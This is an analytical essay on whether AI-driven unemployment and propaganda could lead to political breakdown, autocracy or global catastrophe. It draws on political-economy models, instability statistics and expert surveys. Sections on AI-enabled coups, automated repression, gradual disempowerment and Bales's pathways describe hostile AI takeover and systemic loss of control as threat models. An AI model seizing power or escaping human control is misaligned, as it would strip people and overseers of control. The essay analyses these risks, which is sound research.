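In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson present the best-known theory of why rulers give ordinary people a say. They argue that rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who would then tax them because the elites feared revolution and votes were the only promise the poor would believe.

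In the model, a rich minority holds power, and the poor are able to revolt only in some years. A revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. In years when the poor could revolt, the elite can try to prevent it by handing out money or giving everyone the vote. Handouts cost the elite less over time, but the poor know that the elite will stop paying once the danger passes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three poor people for every rich one, the highest workable tax rate is 50%, and a revolution destroys 55% of the economy.

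| What happens | Yearly income of a poor person | Yearly income of a rich person |
|---|---|---|
| The elite rules and shares nothing | 40 | 280 |
| The elite rules but pays the largest possible handouts | 70 | 190 |
| Everyone can vote | 70 | 190 |
| The poor revolt | 60 | 0 |

If the poor can threaten revolt in only a quarter of years, handouts raise their average income to just 47.5, so they do better by revolting and getting 60 every year. Giving them the vote raises their income to 70 every year, and the rich keep 190 instead of losing everything. But if the poor can threaten revolt in at least two-thirds of years, handouts raise their average income to at least 60, and the rich can keep power by paying handouts.

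Surprisingly, the threat of revolution leads to democracy when it is occasional, but to welfare without the vote when it is constant. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state while its elite stayed in control. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in response to the threat of communism, but did not become a lasting democracy until much later.

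British history partly supports the theory. In 1831, the year after the Swing riots began, the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that the principle of his electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But the 1832 Reform Act left the great majority of people without a vote. In the basic model, a reform like that guarantees the poor nothing, because they still can't outvote the rich. The reforms of 1867 and 1884 fit the theory better.

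Other theories explain elections and property rights without relying on the threat of revolt. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2015) shows that elections can survive as a way for rival elites to share power, even if the public poses no threat. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) argues that rulers may grant secure property rights because they want people to invest. If the first theory is right, elections might continue after the public loses the ability to revolt, though the public might get little from them. The second theory is less reassuring, because rulers would have less reason to encourage ordinary people to invest if machines produced almost everything.

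### Machines that do the repressing

The basic model assumes that revolts always succeed and that elites can't take votes back. AI could make both assumptions false. In *Democratization or Repression?* (1999), Acemoglu and Robinson let the elite respond with repression. If repression is free, the elite never concedes anything. If repression works but costs more than a limited concession, the elite concedes. If the elite can't repress, it has to offer full democracy.

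In the example above, democracy costs each rich person 90 a year. The rich would repress the poor if that cost 30, but would rather share power if it cost 120. Acemoglu and Robinson add that inequality makes repression more likely, because the rich have more to lose from democracy. AI could therefore raise the cost of democracy to the rich by making AI's owners richer, and lower the cost of repression by making policing cheaper.

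Surveillance used to require a lot of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 citizens. Software that transcribes calls, reads messages and recognises faces could now do much of their work. But knowing who the protesters are is of limited use to a government if nobody will stop them, and the Stasi didn't save the East German regime. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, the security forces let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

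Robots might carry out orders that people would refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may disobey, and argues that advanced AI could replace them all with systems loyal to one person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who uses an automated army and police force to suppress uprisings. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI surveillance might create an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

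Forethought says these scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, but no country has replaced its police or army with machines. AI surveillance is already in use, so there will probably be a period when governments can watch almost everyone but still need people to make arrests and fire weapons. During that period, the loyalty of the security forces will matter as much as it did in Leipzig.

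AI systems that replace workers could also make strikes ineffective, according to Forethought. But the power of strikes might not decline steadily, just as wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise before they collapse. Technicians who keep data centres running might be able to paralyse a whole economy by striking, while unemployed accountants would have no work to withhold. A government could pay the technicians well and ignore the accountants.

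### Repression that already uses AI

Governments of every kind already use AI in ways that could help them repress people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare six systems:

- Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in Britain
- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam tested for screening welfare applications
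- Lavender, which Israel's army has used to identify people as targets
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data for the police in China's Xinjiang region
- Sfera, the facial recognition system in Moscow's metro

The researchers found the same features that enable repression in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. Police and security agencies used data that officials had collected for other purposes, legal gaps left misuse undeterred, and staff didn't follow the rules meant to keep a human in control. Some systems also recorded traits such as ethnicity, which makes it easier to single out a minority.

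Courts, journalists and elections can still affect how governments use these systems. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck after a pilot showed that it was biased, whereas the Moscow police have used facial recognition to detain people on their way to protests. We can't tell from the study how much these systems reduce protest or lengthen a ruler's time in office. To find out, researchers would have to compare many places with and without them.

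Untested technology could also cause rulers and citizens to misjudge each other. *Democratization or Repression?* describes how the poor, if unsure of the government's strength, may read a small concession as weakness and revolt. An AI police force that has never faced a mass uprising would create this kind of uncertainty, perhaps even for the people in charge of it.

### Losing power without a coup

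People might also lose power without anyone trying to take it from them. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas survive only if people pass them on. Jan Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* concludes that once human thinking is no longer useful to these systems, we should expect them to drift away from human interests.

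The losses can reinforce one another. People without wages have less money to spend on political campaigns, newspapers or art. AI-made entertainment and news might make it seem normal to hand decisions over to machines. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to write laws that suit them, and those laws could speed up the replacement of workers.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to countries that live on oil. It argues that their governments have little incentive to look after citizens, and that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia levies no income tax on its citizens' wages, and foreigners do most of the private-sector work. Yet when revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, King Abdullah announced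 about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits, but no national elections. That looks a lot like Germany's welfare without votes, and it suggests that rich governments may pay citizens whose work they don't need, as long as they still fear those citizens.

Norway also gets part of its income from oil, but it was a well-established democracy before it found any and has remained one. The order of events therefore seems to matter. A country that gets rich from AI while voters can still remove the government has a much better chance of sharing the money.

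### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Some critics think the gradual disempowerment argument goes wrong when it moves from most people losing power to everyone losing it. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if people stop earning wages, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and those owners are people too. They can also tax any income that AI systems earn for themselves. If AI does what its owners want, Davidson sees no reason why presidents and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose control. He guesses that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks a slow process would give people time to respond. (Davidson co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so he has his own view about which danger deserves more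 attention.)

Kulveit replied online that owning shares protects people only if the state enforces their property rights. Someone who can still work can survive losing their savings, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits can't survive losing that income. He also doubts that official authority guarantees real power, since Britain still collects taxes in the king's name but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them.

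The comparison with kings is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost power by force as well as by gradual drift. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and his son James II fled during a revolution. If anything, this history supports the theory that rulers give up power when they have reason to fear someone.

A better reply concerns competition. If human decisions take days and AI decisions take seconds, a company that asks its AI to win at any cost may well drive out a rival that asks its AI to win while keeping people in charge. Davidson's side can answer that shareholders can let AI run a company and still own it and spend the profits, provided the AI reliably works for them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well developers can align AI. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggests that fully obedient AI would solve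 the problem by acting as an extension of its user, but this wouldn't help people who can't afford such an AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism of both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh. In their accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. This seems right, and the blocked data centres described earlier are a small example. But opposition won't necessarily make things safer. The major social conflict Jedlička expects could interrupt the drift or give a government an excuse to crack down.

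For someone who has lost a job and a political voice, it makes little difference whether a few hundred people still have power or nobody does. Neither outcome looks much like collapse. Jedlička describes the state at the end of gradual disempowerment as effective but without mechanisms for democratic participation.

### How AI could help governments and citizens

AI could also make governments more capable in ways most people would welcome. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that someone will receive the profits from automation, and that governments can tax those profits to support the people who lose their jobs. It adds that such taxes may do less economic damage than taxes on people, since an AI system doesn't respond to a tax by working less and taking more leisure.

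The cost of supporting people who lose their jobs looks manageable if AI makes a country much richer. Suppose a third of adults lose their jobs and the government pays each of them half of the old average income. That would cost about 17% of the old economy, or 11% of the new one if output has grown by half. It is harder to know whether the owners of AI would agree to pay. *How to Count AIs* says people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, but pessimists dispute that their votes will still control the government.

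AI may also make governments more effective. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use it to make better decisions, and an accurate forecast of job losses would help a welfare ministry prepare. The evidence so far is more modest. In late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, for three months. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time, according to results published in 2025. A separate evaluation at Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Today's AI agents can do much more than Copilot could then, so these results probably understate what is now possible.

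A government can use the same capacity to help or harm its citizens. To pay everyone a basic income, it has to know who they are and where to send the money. Sania and colleagues found governments using centralised administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, so a dictator could use an efficient welfare system to punish opponents.

AI can help citizens organise too. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, attributes changes in the threat of revolution to changes in people's ability to act together. In the petition experiments, conversations with AI got more people to act, and mobile phones had a similar effect in Africa during economic downturns. But a government that can read citizens' messages can arrest the organisers before they act.

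Small groups may gain more from AI than mass movements. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that AI systems with strong hacking skills reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a state. That would weaken governments in one sense, because a few people could shut down a payment system or a power grid, though they would need far more than hacking to govern the country afterwards.

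### What decides the outcome

A country could break down, end up with an entrenched autocracy or adapt. The main conditions that favour each outcome are these:

| | Breakdown | Entrenched autocracy | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Jobs disappear before the government can pay support or control unrest | Rulers automate repression before the public can force concessions | Elections and budgets can keep up |
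| Ownership of AI | Foreign companies, or rival factions at home | The ruler or a few allies | Many owners whom the government can tax |
| Security forces | Divided or unpaid | Loyal to the ruler, or automated | Loyal to the law |
| State capacity beforehand | Low | High, with weak courts and elections | High, with strong courts and elections |

The same technology could therefore strengthen some governments and weaken others. The United States and China have the leading AI companies and powerful states, so entrenched autocracy is a more plausible danger there than state failure. A poorer country that loses its call centres to foreign AI would be more likely to break down, although its rulers could still buy surveillance systems from abroad.

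Governments in rich countries are unlikely to stop needing workers soon. Bastani and colleagues calculate that a large wave of automation in the private sector would reduce labour's share of the European Union's income by 8 to 10 percentage points. At the pace of recent decades, a fall that large would take at least forty years. Even if AI caused it in five years, workers would still earn around half of all income, and governments would depend heavily on taxing them. The strongest version of the oil-state argument applies only if machines do most of the work.

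### Breakdown first, autocracy afterwards

Breakdown and autocracy can also happen one after the other. France had a revolution in 1848 and soon gave all men the vote. In 1850 new restrictions took it away from 2.8 million of them, and in 1851 Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in a coup. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), another paper by Acemoglu and Robinson, offers a reason for such reversals. Democracies redistribute more money than elites want, which gives elites a motive for a coup, especially in very unequal societies.

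AI could give people a reason to revolt early. If they expect the government to have reliable robot police in ten years, they have little reason to trust a promise to support them after that. Even the right to vote would be a weak guarantee, because the government could cancel elections without fear of revolt. In the example with invented numbers, the poor can expect to fall back to 40 once they lose the ability to revolt, so they do better by revolting now and getting 60. The most dangerous period would then be just before rulers can automate repression. Jedlička similarly argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

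People probably don't behave this strategically. In the model, the poor act as a single player, and only those who join a revolution share in the gains. In reality, each person would rather let someone else face the police.

More likely, unrest or a deadlocked parliament leads frightened voters or politicians to accept emergency rule, and the new ruler then uses AI to stay in power. Whether such a regime counts as a global catastrophe depends partly on how long it could last. AI-based rule needs electricity, chips, data centres and people to maintain them, so it could follow riots or a paralysed government much more easily than state failure like Somalia's after 1991. Someone who seized power in a country without reliable electricity would have to rule it with soldiers and informers, as earlier dictators did.

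## Could political breakdown become a global catastrophe, and how likely is it?

Political breakdown happens in some countries every year, but so far it has not caused a global catastrophe. AI could cause one this way only if it led to breakdown in countries where breakdown is now rare, and if the damage spread across borders or became permanent.

### How often countries break down

The best-known statistical model of breakdown comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. An episode could be a civil war, a mass killing by the state, the overthrow of a democracy or the collapse of central government. A country that was stable one year had roughly a 2% chance of an episode starting the next.

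Goldstone and colleagues matched each episode with three stable countries from the same region and year, then compared conditions two years before the trouble began. Four facts about a country were enough to sort the unstable cases from the stable ones more than 80% of the time:

| Condition two years earlier | Odds of instability |
|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 37 times those of a full autocracy |
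| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring countries | 22 times those of other countries |
| High infant mortality | 7 times those of a country with low infant mortality |
| Severe state discrimination against a minority | Twice those of other countries |

The type of government mattered most. A partial democracy holds competitive elections, but either they are not fully free and fair or political participation is not securely established. Factionalism means that rival blocs refuse to compromise and treat politics as winner-take-all. Full democracies, which included every rich Western country, were not reliably less stable than full autocracies.

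Recession, inflation, public debt, inequality and exposure to the media added nothing once the model included these four facts. This seems to weaken the five-step argument, but job loss and propaganda could still lead to breakdown by changing a country's type of government. If they made politics more factional and elections less fair, a safe democracy would move into the most dangerous category. The model would then attribute the danger to type of government, even if unemployment had caused the change.

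A high-risk rating does not mean that a country will probably collapse. When Goldstone and colleagues tested the model on 1995–2004, 18 of the 21 new episodes began in countries it had placed in the riskiest fifth. But it also gave that rating 233 times to countries that stayed stable, so only about 7% of its high-risk ratings were followed by an episode.

The model has also become less accurate. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that its accuracy peaked in the years its creators had used to test it and has been relatively poor since. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time. The 2% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how rare breakdown has been, but the model is of little use for judging a pressure that did not exist when its data were collected.

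### Does wealth protect democracy?

Mass unemployment caused by AI would probably hit rich democracies first, and rich democracies have been remarkably durable. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and calculated how often democracies died at each level of income:

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Chance that a democracy dies in a given year |
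|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 3.6% |
| $4,001–6,000 | 1.4% |
| Over $6,000 | 0.1% |

The last row represents one breakdown in 740 years of democratic government. In today's money, $6,000 is about $18,000, far below the average income in any large Western country. No democracy in the sample broke down with an income above $7,000, but that group covers only 619 years of democracy. Even with a risk of 0.5% a year, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing no breakdowns in that time.

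Later researchers have questioned whether wealth itself is what protects countries. In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues argue that a country's history can make it both rich and democratic. When they control for such lasting differences between countries, the link between income and democracy disappears. On this view, a country that suddenly became rich from AI would not become safer.

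Rau and Stokes (2024) reach a more worrying conclusion in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*. They study democratic erosion, in which elected leaders weaken the courts, the press and the legislature. This has become a more common threat to democracy than military coups. They identify 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, and find that income inequality predicts them better than national income does. In any given year, a country as equal as Sweden has a 4% chance of being in a period of erosion, compared with 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States and 31% for one as unequal as South Africa. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. If AI raised the US figure from 38 to 48, their simplest model would put the country's risk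 at about 15%.

That calculation assumes inequality causes erosion, which is uncertain. Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon (2025), in *Inequality, income, and democracy in perspective*, describe earlier results on inequality and democracy as mixed, and Schechtl (2025) calls the evidence on democratic erosion inconclusive. Erosion is also much milder than breakdown. Of the 22 countries, Rau and Stokes count only Venezuela as having become an autocracy by the end of the period.

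### When average income rises but most people get poorer

AI could raise a country's average income while lowering the income of its typical citizen, although the two have usually moved together. Suppose eight households each have an income of $50,000 and two each have $150,000. If AI cut the income of the eight to $20,000 and raised that of the two to $500,000, average income would rise from $70,000 to $116,000, but most households would lose 60% of their income.

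The income table doesn't show what happens to a democracy like that. Przeworski and Limongi deliberately set income distribution aside. They also left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil, and those countries are the nearest existing model of an economy that can grow without most people's work.

The answer probably depends on why wealth protects democracy. It may be that comfortable people have too much to lose from a coup or a civil war, in which case the eight households would no longer provide that protection. If instead wealth protects democracy because rich governments can afford courts, police and benefits, the protection would last as long as the government could tax the other two. Studies of inequality slightly support the first explanation, but no country has yet grown fast while most of its people lost their wages.

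### From one country to many

Political breakdown could become a global catastrophe if many countries broke down together, because few would be left to send food, lend money or take in refugees. Breakdown in a single country, however terrible, would not be a global catastrophe.

How realistic that is depends on whether the countries share a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten large countries has a 10% chance of breaking down within a decade. If their risks are independent, the chance that all ten break down is one in ten billion. Now suppose that most of the risk comes from a single AI shock, which has a 10% chance of happening and would give each country an 80% chance of breakdown. Each country's own risk can still be 10%, but the chance that all ten break down is now about 1%. AI could plausibly be such a shared cause, since companies everywhere can buy the same systems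 at about the same time.

Political crises come in waves. Goldstone and colleagues found spikes in the early 1960s and early 1990s, and revolts spread rapidly across Europe in 1848 and the Arab world in 2011. But none of these waves brought down more than a minority of the world's governments. An AI shock would not hit all countries equally, because they differ in their welfare systems, the age of their democracies and how much office work they do.

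The Depression of the 1930s suggests that the damage could also spread through war. It hit most of the world at once, and most governments survived it, but a dictatorship took over Germany, one of the strongest countries, and started a war that killed about 3% of the world's population. The greatest danger to other countries may therefore come from one powerful state that breaks down politically but keeps its army.

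### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons make that danger worse than it was in the 1930s. Researchers led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mainly because soot in the atmosphere would ruin harvests.

By Goldstone and colleagues' definitions, nuclear-armed states went through serious disorder at least five times before 2004: in China from 1966 and again from 1988, in the Soviet Union as it fell apart in 1991, in Russia from 1994, and in Pakistan in the late 1990s. In August 1991, plotters attempting a coup in Moscow cut President Gorbachev off from the equipment he needed to authorise a nuclear strike. When the Soviet Union dissolved four months later, about 1,900 long-range warheads were left in Ukraine. Russia had taken them all back by 1996, partly with American funding.

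No one used a nuclear weapon in any of these crises, but five cases provide limited reassurance. If each had carried a 10% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been a 59% chance of getting through all five without one. The Soviet case went well partly because a stable and rich United States was willing to help. If AI had disrupted the US government at the same time, that help might not have come.

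### Recovery from collapse

Societies have recovered from far worse than a change of regime. Japan and West Germany lost millions of people and many of their cities in the Second World War, yet both were producing more than before the war by the mid-1950s. Recovery from a deeper collapse can take much longer, but neither the fall of the Han dynasty nor the fall of Rome permanently limited what humanity could do. After the Han dynasty fell in 220, China was divided for most of the next four centuries. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to a few tens of thousands, and did not reach a million again until the twentieth century.

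These recoveries are imperfect evidence about a global collapse. In each case, other societies kept their knowledge, trade and institutions, and could pass them on. Most people in the ancient world were farmers who could feed themselves when their government disappeared, but people in a modern city could not. On the other hand, useful knowledge now exists in millions of copies around the world.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of an existential catastrophe. People live in widely scattered places and varied circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone predicting extinction or permanent collapse therefore has to explain why survival and recovery would fail everywhere. Unemployment and propaganda alone can't explain this, because they don't destroy farmland, kill most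 of the population or erase knowledge. Extinction or permanent collapse would also require something like a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a form of rule that people could never remove.

### Bales's three pathways

Bales relies mainly on the last of these possibilities. He describes three ways a polycrisis could end in existential catastrophe, and calls all three speculative.

**Extreme concentration of power.** A few people, companies or countries get most of the benefits of AI. Automated armies and surveillance protect them, and disinformation makes it harder for others to organise against them. Their lead then grows because access to AI gives them more power, which gives them better access.

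**Systemic loss of control.** Governments and companies hand over more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind. The systems compete to advance their owners' narrow interests, or pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as GDP, at the expense of human wellbeing. This resembles gradual disempowerment, but Bales thinks a society weakened by a polycrisis would find it harder to notice the problem and agree on a solution.

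**Easier AI takeover.** A hostile AI would need less skill and ambition to seize power from a society that had already concentrated it or handed it to machines. Bales compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Americas, which some historians think was easier where an empire had centralized power, because a single strike could capture so much of it. He concedes that a polycrisis might also make people warier of AI, but doubts that this would offset the damage.

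Each of these pathways ends with someone or something firmly in control, rather than in lasting disorder. Unemployment and propaganda contribute by weakening resistance beforehand. To reach these outcomes, Bales also drops his initial assumption that power stays spread among many governments and companies. That is reasonable, because he is asking what the polycrisis might lead to, but his description of the crisis does not by itself establish that a catastrophe would follow.

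The first pathway is existential only if the concentration of power lasts almost indefinitely, and dictatorships have not been nearly that durable. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, about 2.1% of dictatorships gave way to democracy each year. At that rate, a dictatorship has less than a 2% chance of lasting 200 years. It would need a yearly risk about thirty times lower to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. AI might lower the risk that far by removing some of the usual causes of a dictatorship's fall, such as disloyal soldiers and succession disputes. But the regime would also have to survive foreign rivals and faults in its own machines for centuries.

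### Risk factors

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a weaker claim that is easier to defend. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or people less able to respond to one, without being a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which probably wouldn't wipe out humanity but might lead to the use or invention of weapons that could.

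They propose that AI already acts as a risk factor, even without matching human intelligence, through its effects on information and on the balance of power between governments, companies and citizens. For example, a race between the United States and China to build better AI could make the two countries less willing to cooperate on other dangers. But they present their proposal as a hypothesis, don't estimate the size of the effect, and say little about how AI could reduce existential risk.

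A risk factor can matter even if it rarely leads to disaster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that severe political disorder in the major powers has a 10% chance of happening this century, and would raise the risk of existential catastrophe from all other causes from 5% to 7%. The chance of disorder would then add 0.2 percentage points to the total risk. That is a small increase, but 0.2% of 8 billion people is 16 million, not counting anyone who might live later.

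### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts considered 24 AI risks over the following five years, rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

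The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Their average estimate was 18% for concentration of power and 13% for false information. For inequality and unemployment, it was 11% even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

These numbers depend on an unusually low threshold for "catastrophic". More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss of $100 billion, about 0.3% of what the American economy produces in a year. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries who lost a year of work would meet that definition, even if society as a whole were flourishing. An authoritarian takeover of a single country counted only as "severe", one level lower. The figure for false information covers AI systems that mislead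 people by accident, so it doesn't measure the danger of propaganda. The survey had a separate category for deliberate disinformation.

The participants may also have been more worried than their colleagues, since some had volunteered and all were rating their own specialities. Forecasters tend to give lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting put it at about 0.4%. The two groups debated at length but barely changed each other's minds.

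AI researchers gave an answer similar to the specialists'. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. A slightly different wording of the question raised the median to 10%, so many respondents probably didn't have a firm number in mind. Large majorities also thought several other dangers deserved substantial or extreme concern, including false information (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%) and worsening inequality (71%).

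Forecasters expect job losses well short of mass unemployment. In a 2026 study, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The typical member of each group expected only a small decline in American labour force participation by 2030, much of which would happen anyway as the population ages. When asked to assume very rapid progress in AI, the economists expected participation to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall to AI. AI's half amounts to roughly 10 million jobs, or about 6% of today's labour force, spread over more than two decades.

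The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, doesn't estimate probabilities. It says that economists disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate, and that early evidence shows no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. It also says that in experiments, AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that documented real-world use of AI for manipulation is not yet widespread.

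None of these sources estimates the risk from job loss and propaganda combined. The Delphi study covered unemployment and disinformation separately, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the chance of several catastrophes happening together. The 2026 forecasts cover only the economy. The extinction surveys cover the total risk from AI, which would include this route but also hostile machines and engineered diseases, so a respondent who answered 5% might have attributed almost none of that to political breakdown.

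### Narayanan and Kapoor's dissent

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also doubt the power of AI misinformation, think such percentages are guesses that look more precise than they are, and are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of many similar houses, and engineers can estimate the risk of a rocket failure from the physics. But nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a tested theory of how they happen.

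The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society slowly. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers, and the essay expects AI to meet similar obstacles. This would give governments time to adapt. Rapid progress in AI capabilities doesn't refute the argument, which is about how quickly organisations change. But software spreads faster than electric motors, and an AI agent that can do a whole job requires less reorganisation than a tool that does part of one.

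Narayanan and Kapoor take both job loss and propaganda seriously. They count large job losses in particular occupations, inequality, declining trust and democratic backsliding among AI's real dangers, and consider them more important than speculative catastrophes. They therefore accept much of the evidence for the early steps of the argument, but see little reason to expect the last one.

### Multiplying the steps

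The obvious way to estimate the risk from the whole sequence is to give each step a probability and multiply. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| Step | Chance, if all the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| AI causes mass unemployment in several large economies | 0.3 |
| AI propaganda makes the political effects much worse | 0.4 |
| Political order breaks down in at least one major power | 0.2 |
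| The breakdown leads to a global or permanent catastrophe | 0.1 |

The result is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0024, or 0.24%, which is about one chance in 400.

Each probability must assume the earlier steps have happened. The chance of breakdown in a major power might be only 2% in ordinary times but 20% after years of mass unemployment and intense propaganda. Using the ordinary figure would give 0.024%, which is ten times too low.

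People often make this mistake because the steps tend to share causes. Suppose modern societies are equally likely to be fragile or sturdy, and each of the four steps has a 60% chance of happening if they are fragile and a 10% chance if they are sturdy. Each step then has an average chance of 35%, and multiplying four of those gives 1.5%. The correct chance of all four happening is 6.5%, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that societies are fragile, where every step is likely. If the first step did happen, it would be a strong sign of fragility, and the estimates for the later steps should rise.

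Multiplying the steps' probabilities also leaves out routes that skip a step. If mass unemployment, once it occurred, had a 1% chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship without propaganda, that would add 0.3 percentage points to the total risk, more than the original four-step route does. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that blocking one step makes that route safer but may leave others open.

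The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times higher, even though any future with both events also includes the break in relations. A vivid account of layoffs, deepfakes and riots could mislead readers in the same way.

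Reasonable people could disagree so much that a single estimate is almost useless. A sceptic might give the four steps probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.001%. A pessimist might choose 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which give 4.3%, more than 4,000 times as much. They disagree most about the final step, where their probabilities differ by a factor of thirty. That step also has the least direct evidence, because no political breakdown has ever permanently ended humanity's prospects, and none has happened in a world with advanced AI.

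## What could stop job loss and propaganda from leading to breakdown?

Governments can do little to stop companies abroad from replacing workers with AI. They have more control over who gets the profits, what happens to people who lose their jobs, and how easily propagandists can pass off fakes as real. The evidence is better for the economic remedies than for those aimed at propaganda.

### Budget cuts and unrest

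Governments that run short of money in a slump often cut spending, and the cuts may cause more unrest than the slump. *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) counts riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents a year when government spending was rising, 2.7 when it fell by more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 when it fell by 5% or more. Tax rises had little effect on the number of incidents.

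Recessions can cause both spending cuts and anger, so Ponticelli and Voth also account for economic growth. In their model, for a country of 10 million people whose economy is shrinking by 2% a year, increasing the spending cut from 1% to 10% of GDP raises the expected number of incidents from 0.11 to 0.72 a year. If the economy shrinks by 10% instead and the cut stays at 1%, the number rises only to 0.27. In the data since 1970, changes in unemployment had no clear relationship with unrest once the model included spending cuts. That counts against the idea that job loss leads directly to disorder, although few of these countries came close to mass unemployment.

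The size of the effect is very uncertain. Governments tend to copy their neighbours' budget policies, so Ponticelli and Voth also looked only at the cuts that neighbours' earlier decisions predicted. With this method, a cut of 2.5% of GDP led to 1.7 extra incidents per 10 million people, compared with 0.16 in the simpler analysis. Ponticelli and Voth suggest that politicians avoid cuts when they expect trouble, which would make the simpler figure too low.

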